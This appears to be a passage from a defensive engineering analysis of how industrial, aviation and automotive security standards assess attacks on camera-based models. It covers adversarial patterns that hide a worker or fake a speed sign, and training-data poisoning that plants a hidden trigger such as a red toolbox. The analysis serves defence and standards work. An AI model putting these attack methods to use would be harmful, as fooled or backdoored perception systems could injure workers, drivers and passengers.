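| Required tests | Stop function and security requirements | Security measures, including refutation | Cybersecurity goal, by a method the company chooses |
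| Who reacts after release | Model supplier and plant owner | Design holder and airline | Carmaker |

### The robot cell

The pattern is again on a worker's overalls. The safety team should record in its IEC 61508 hazard analysis that someone could fool the camera and that the arm could then kill. The team might also do the recommended threat analysis and pass the hazard to the security engineers.

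The security engineers divide the system into zones and conduits, using a diagram that shows the camera, the controller and the cable between them. **They miss the pattern at this step because it does not travel along any line in the diagram, which leaves them no path to assess.** Later tests will cover the cable, the passwords and whether the arm stops for people in ordinary clothes, but not the pattern.

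The engineers could fix this by drawing the camera's field of view as a conduit from an untrusted zone containing everyone who can walk in front of the lens. IEC 62443 describes conduits broadly enough to include a field of view, though few engineers would think of light as a connection. The engineers would then have to ask who can use the conduit and what protection it needs.

A target of SL 2 requires protection against deliberate attackers with simple means. Such attackers probably could not develop a new pattern, but they could print a published one. Once a pattern was published, the protection would no longer meet the target, even though the target had not changed. The plant owner should therefore list new publications among the reasons to repeat the assessment.

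The robot builder can also use memory, as the cars do. If the arm stays stopped after a single detection until someone resets it, the pattern has to work in every frame as the worker approaches. This helps less than the formula pⁿ suggests, because successive frames are not independent. A better addition is a light barrier at the entrance that slows the arm whenever anything crosses the beam. The camera then controls only whether the slowed arm stops completely, so a successful attack is less likely to kill.

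For the poisoning attack, suppose the contractor labels people carrying a red toolbox as background. The robot builder receives a signed model that passes its tests. **The altered pictures drop out if the supplier leaves data sets off the list of components for its threat analysis under IEC 62443-4-1.**

The robot builder could require in the purchase contract a record of who labelled and who checked each picture. It could also photograph workers with the tools, bags and clothing found in the plant and use these pictures as an additional test. This won't reveal every trigger, but an attacker needs an object that attracts no attention in the plant, and the builder can photograph such objects. After delivery, operators should report any failure to detect a person to the security team as well as to maintenance, since a repair technician would probably clean the lens and close the report.

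### The landing aid

The landing aid resembles the one in EASA's worked example with the company Daedalean. The printed pattern is again a set of coloured sheets in a field.

Under DO-326A, engineers can exclude the sheets as soon as they define the security scope, because the sheets are arguably a physical attack. A manufacturer that also follows EASA's non-binding objective IS-01 should put them back in scope.

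The engineers can remedy this simply within the existing process. They can record the threat condition "the display shows a false centreline" without first deciding whether light counts as electronic interaction. They can then list the camera's view among the interfaces at the perimeter and write a threat scenario for the sheets.

The safety team might rate a false centreline as major and assign DAL C to the model. If the team rates a false centreline combined with fog and falsified radio guidance as hazardous, the measure that protects against that combination needs SAL 3.

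Under DO-356A the model can remain at DAL C, but the Italian Ministero della Difesa's military directive does not allow an item's DAL to be lower than the assurance level assigned in the security analysis. Protection against a hazardous effect would therefore raise the model to DAL B. EASA does not currently accept learned models at that level. The directive and EASA's limit apply to different aircraft, but a manufacturer that followed both could not use the model.

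The greater distance makes the attack harder than on a road. The fake signs described above worked from up to 30 metres. If such a sign is 75 cm wide, a pattern would have to be almost 40 metres wide to look as large from 1.5 km away. A different lens would change that figure, and an attack close to the runway could use a smaller pattern. But anyone laying out such a pattern risks being seen, and the security team can reasonably consider that when judging the attack's likelihood.

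Testers are required to try to break the model's resistance to patterns only if the manufacturer classifies it as a security measure. The manufacturer should therefore explicitly classify it as one in its security plan and agree this with the authority.

The poisoned pictures are easier to recognise as an attack, but their source may be out of scope. When no intelligence about attackers is available, the Italian directive requires engineers to consider at least supply chain attacks, but it also allows them to leave supply chain management out of the assessed system. **A manufacturer could therefore list the attack and then leave it unassessed by excluding the contractor's office from the security scope.** Part-IS requires the manufacturer to manage such risks as an organisation, but the contractor probably holds no aviation approval, so the manufacturer would have to impose those duties by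 contract.

Engineers can check the labels on runway pictures unusually well if the aircraft that took the pictures also recorded its position and attitude. They can calculate where the surveyed runway should appear in each picture and compare that with the label. They would notice a label that is 20 metres off, even if the same contractor had also mislabelled the test pictures. The manufacturer can present this comparison as evidence for EASA's objectives on data quality and information security.

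After release, the airline reports suspicious events and the holder of the design approval assesses them. Under the Italian directive, a significant change in the threat, such as a new attack method, reopens the security analysis even if the aircraft has not changed. Engineers then assess the effect on the aircraft and may carry out a penetration test. The assurance level usually stays the same, but they may have to add security requirements.

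### The speed sign reader

The experiments suggest that the carmaker should worry more about fake signs than hidden ones. Suppose someone puts up a poster beside a motorway that drivers see as artwork but the camera reads as a 5 km/h limit. The car brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind. The engineers rate the injuries S3, so the impact rating is severe.

The middle column below shows feasibility points that might be chosen before anyone has published a method. The right-hand column shows the points after a method is published, which lowers the required expertise and changes nothing else.

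| Factor | No published method | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to 1 month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: expert, then proficient | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item: public | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity: moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **14** | **11** |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |
| Risk value with severe impact | 4 | 5 |

Changing the assumed expertise alone raises the risk from 4 to the maximum. The other values are debatable too. Knowledge counts as public because the attacker can develop the poster on freely available models. Equipment counts as standard because a computer and a large printer suffice. The window of opportunity counts as moderate because someone has to put up the poster unnoticed and it has to stay there.

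An attacker who already knows the method probably needs less than a month. The fake sign generator takes 27 minutes per picture, and Wang and colleagues tested 14 signs, three times each, in a little over two hours per car. An attacker whose patterns usually fail can therefore try many in a few days.

Publication would normally reduce the time an attack takes as well as the expertise it requires. If the original researchers needed five months, their attack scores 17 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 27, which makes feasibility very low and gives a risk value of 2. If someone repeats their work within a week using the same poster, the score is 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8 and the risk value is 5.

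Other attacks show the same sensitivity. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, calculated that the score for disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses drops from 27 points to 11 when the attacker can copy a published method. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), the score for an attack on a simulated lane-keeping system fell from 21 points to 8 when the attacker could learn the car's behaviour from recorded messages instead of needing confidential design data and expert skills. The risk value rose from 3 to 5, although the car left its lane by about as much as before.

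Other permitted methods give other answers. If the engineers use only the attack vector and regard the poster as a physical attack, its feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2. The method based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System has the same effect. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can reach at most

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An engineer could object that the attacker never touches the car and choose "adjacent" instead of "physical". The attack vector method then gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

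Even for a conventional attack, the risk value depends on the rating method. In an example in ISO/SAE 21434, a forged signal that switches off the headlamps has a risk value of 4. In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) rated a corresponding attack using likelihood and skill levels from a public catalogue and got 3. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) studied attacks on learned models in vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. They use four values, which have to be interpreted separately.

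Breier and Hou's most useful proposal is to rate an attack as if the attacker were copying a known method, because a car may stay in service for well over a decade. They also assume that a component does not resist an attack until there is evidence that it does. They wrote these rules for attacks on hardware, but the rules apply equally well to posters, and ISO/SAE 21434 allows them because it does not prescribe a rating method. Attacks on speed signs have been published since 2019, so there is little reason to assume that an attacker has to start from nothing.

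So far, the process has handled the poster quite well. The engineers have identified a severe risk and written a cybersecurity goal that the car shall follow only genuine speed limits. They can protect the messages between the camera and cruise control, but the developers are responsible for the model. **The requirements for the model leave out the poster** because nobody is clearly required to pass the goal on to the developers.

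If the carmaker does pass it on as a critical scenario under ISO/PAS 8800, it should add a specific test, for example one with a set number of attempts to create fake signs and pass marks at several distances. It should not expect a filter to solve the problem. In the fake sign experiments, one filter reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. With another filter, the model still recognised 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

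It may be better to change how the car uses the model's output. If the cruise control never brakes hard because of a sign alone, the worst result might be a moderate injury. The model is as easy to fool as before, so attack feasibility stays high, but the example matrix now gives a risk value of 3 instead of 5.

The car could also compare each sign with a map. The standard's feasibility points do not reflect how reliably such a check detects an attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* proposes adding this to one of the standard's example formulas, where I is the impact, F the feasibility and E the fraction of the attack that goes undetected:

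R = 1 + I × F × E

For a severe impact and high feasibility, I × F is 4. A map check that catches 90% of fake signs on average would reduce R from 5 to 1.4. But an attacker who can choose the place could pick a stretch with roadworks, where the map is out of date. The check may catch nothing there, which would leave R at 5. The carmaker should therefore calculate E for the worst plausible road instead of the average one.

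Suppose that to poison the pictures, the contractor needs up to a month (4 points), proficient skills (3), confidential knowledge of the labelling process (7), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). The sum is 18, which means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. If the company collects its pictures from the open web, knowledge and opportunity could both drop to 0 points, which would lower the sum to 7 and raise the risk value to 5.

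The engineers will do this calculation only if they think of the training data. They leave the poisoned pictures off the list of assets because the data is not part of the car. Even Pavlitska and colleagues, who do assess poisoning, exclude the training pipeline from the assets and record the attack under the behaviour of the finished model. This captures the danger but makes it easy to overlook the training pipeline, where someone could prevent the attack. A carmaker can add the data set and the labelling process to the list and pass the resulting requirements to the supplier by contract.

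Once the cars are on the road, UN Regulation No. 155 makes the carmaker responsible for monitoring attacks. The carmaker can investigate a suspected trigger only if the supplier has kept the training pictures and recorded who labelled each one. Engineers who find one poisoned picture can then check every other picture the same person labelled. Otherwise, they might have to discard the data and train the model again.
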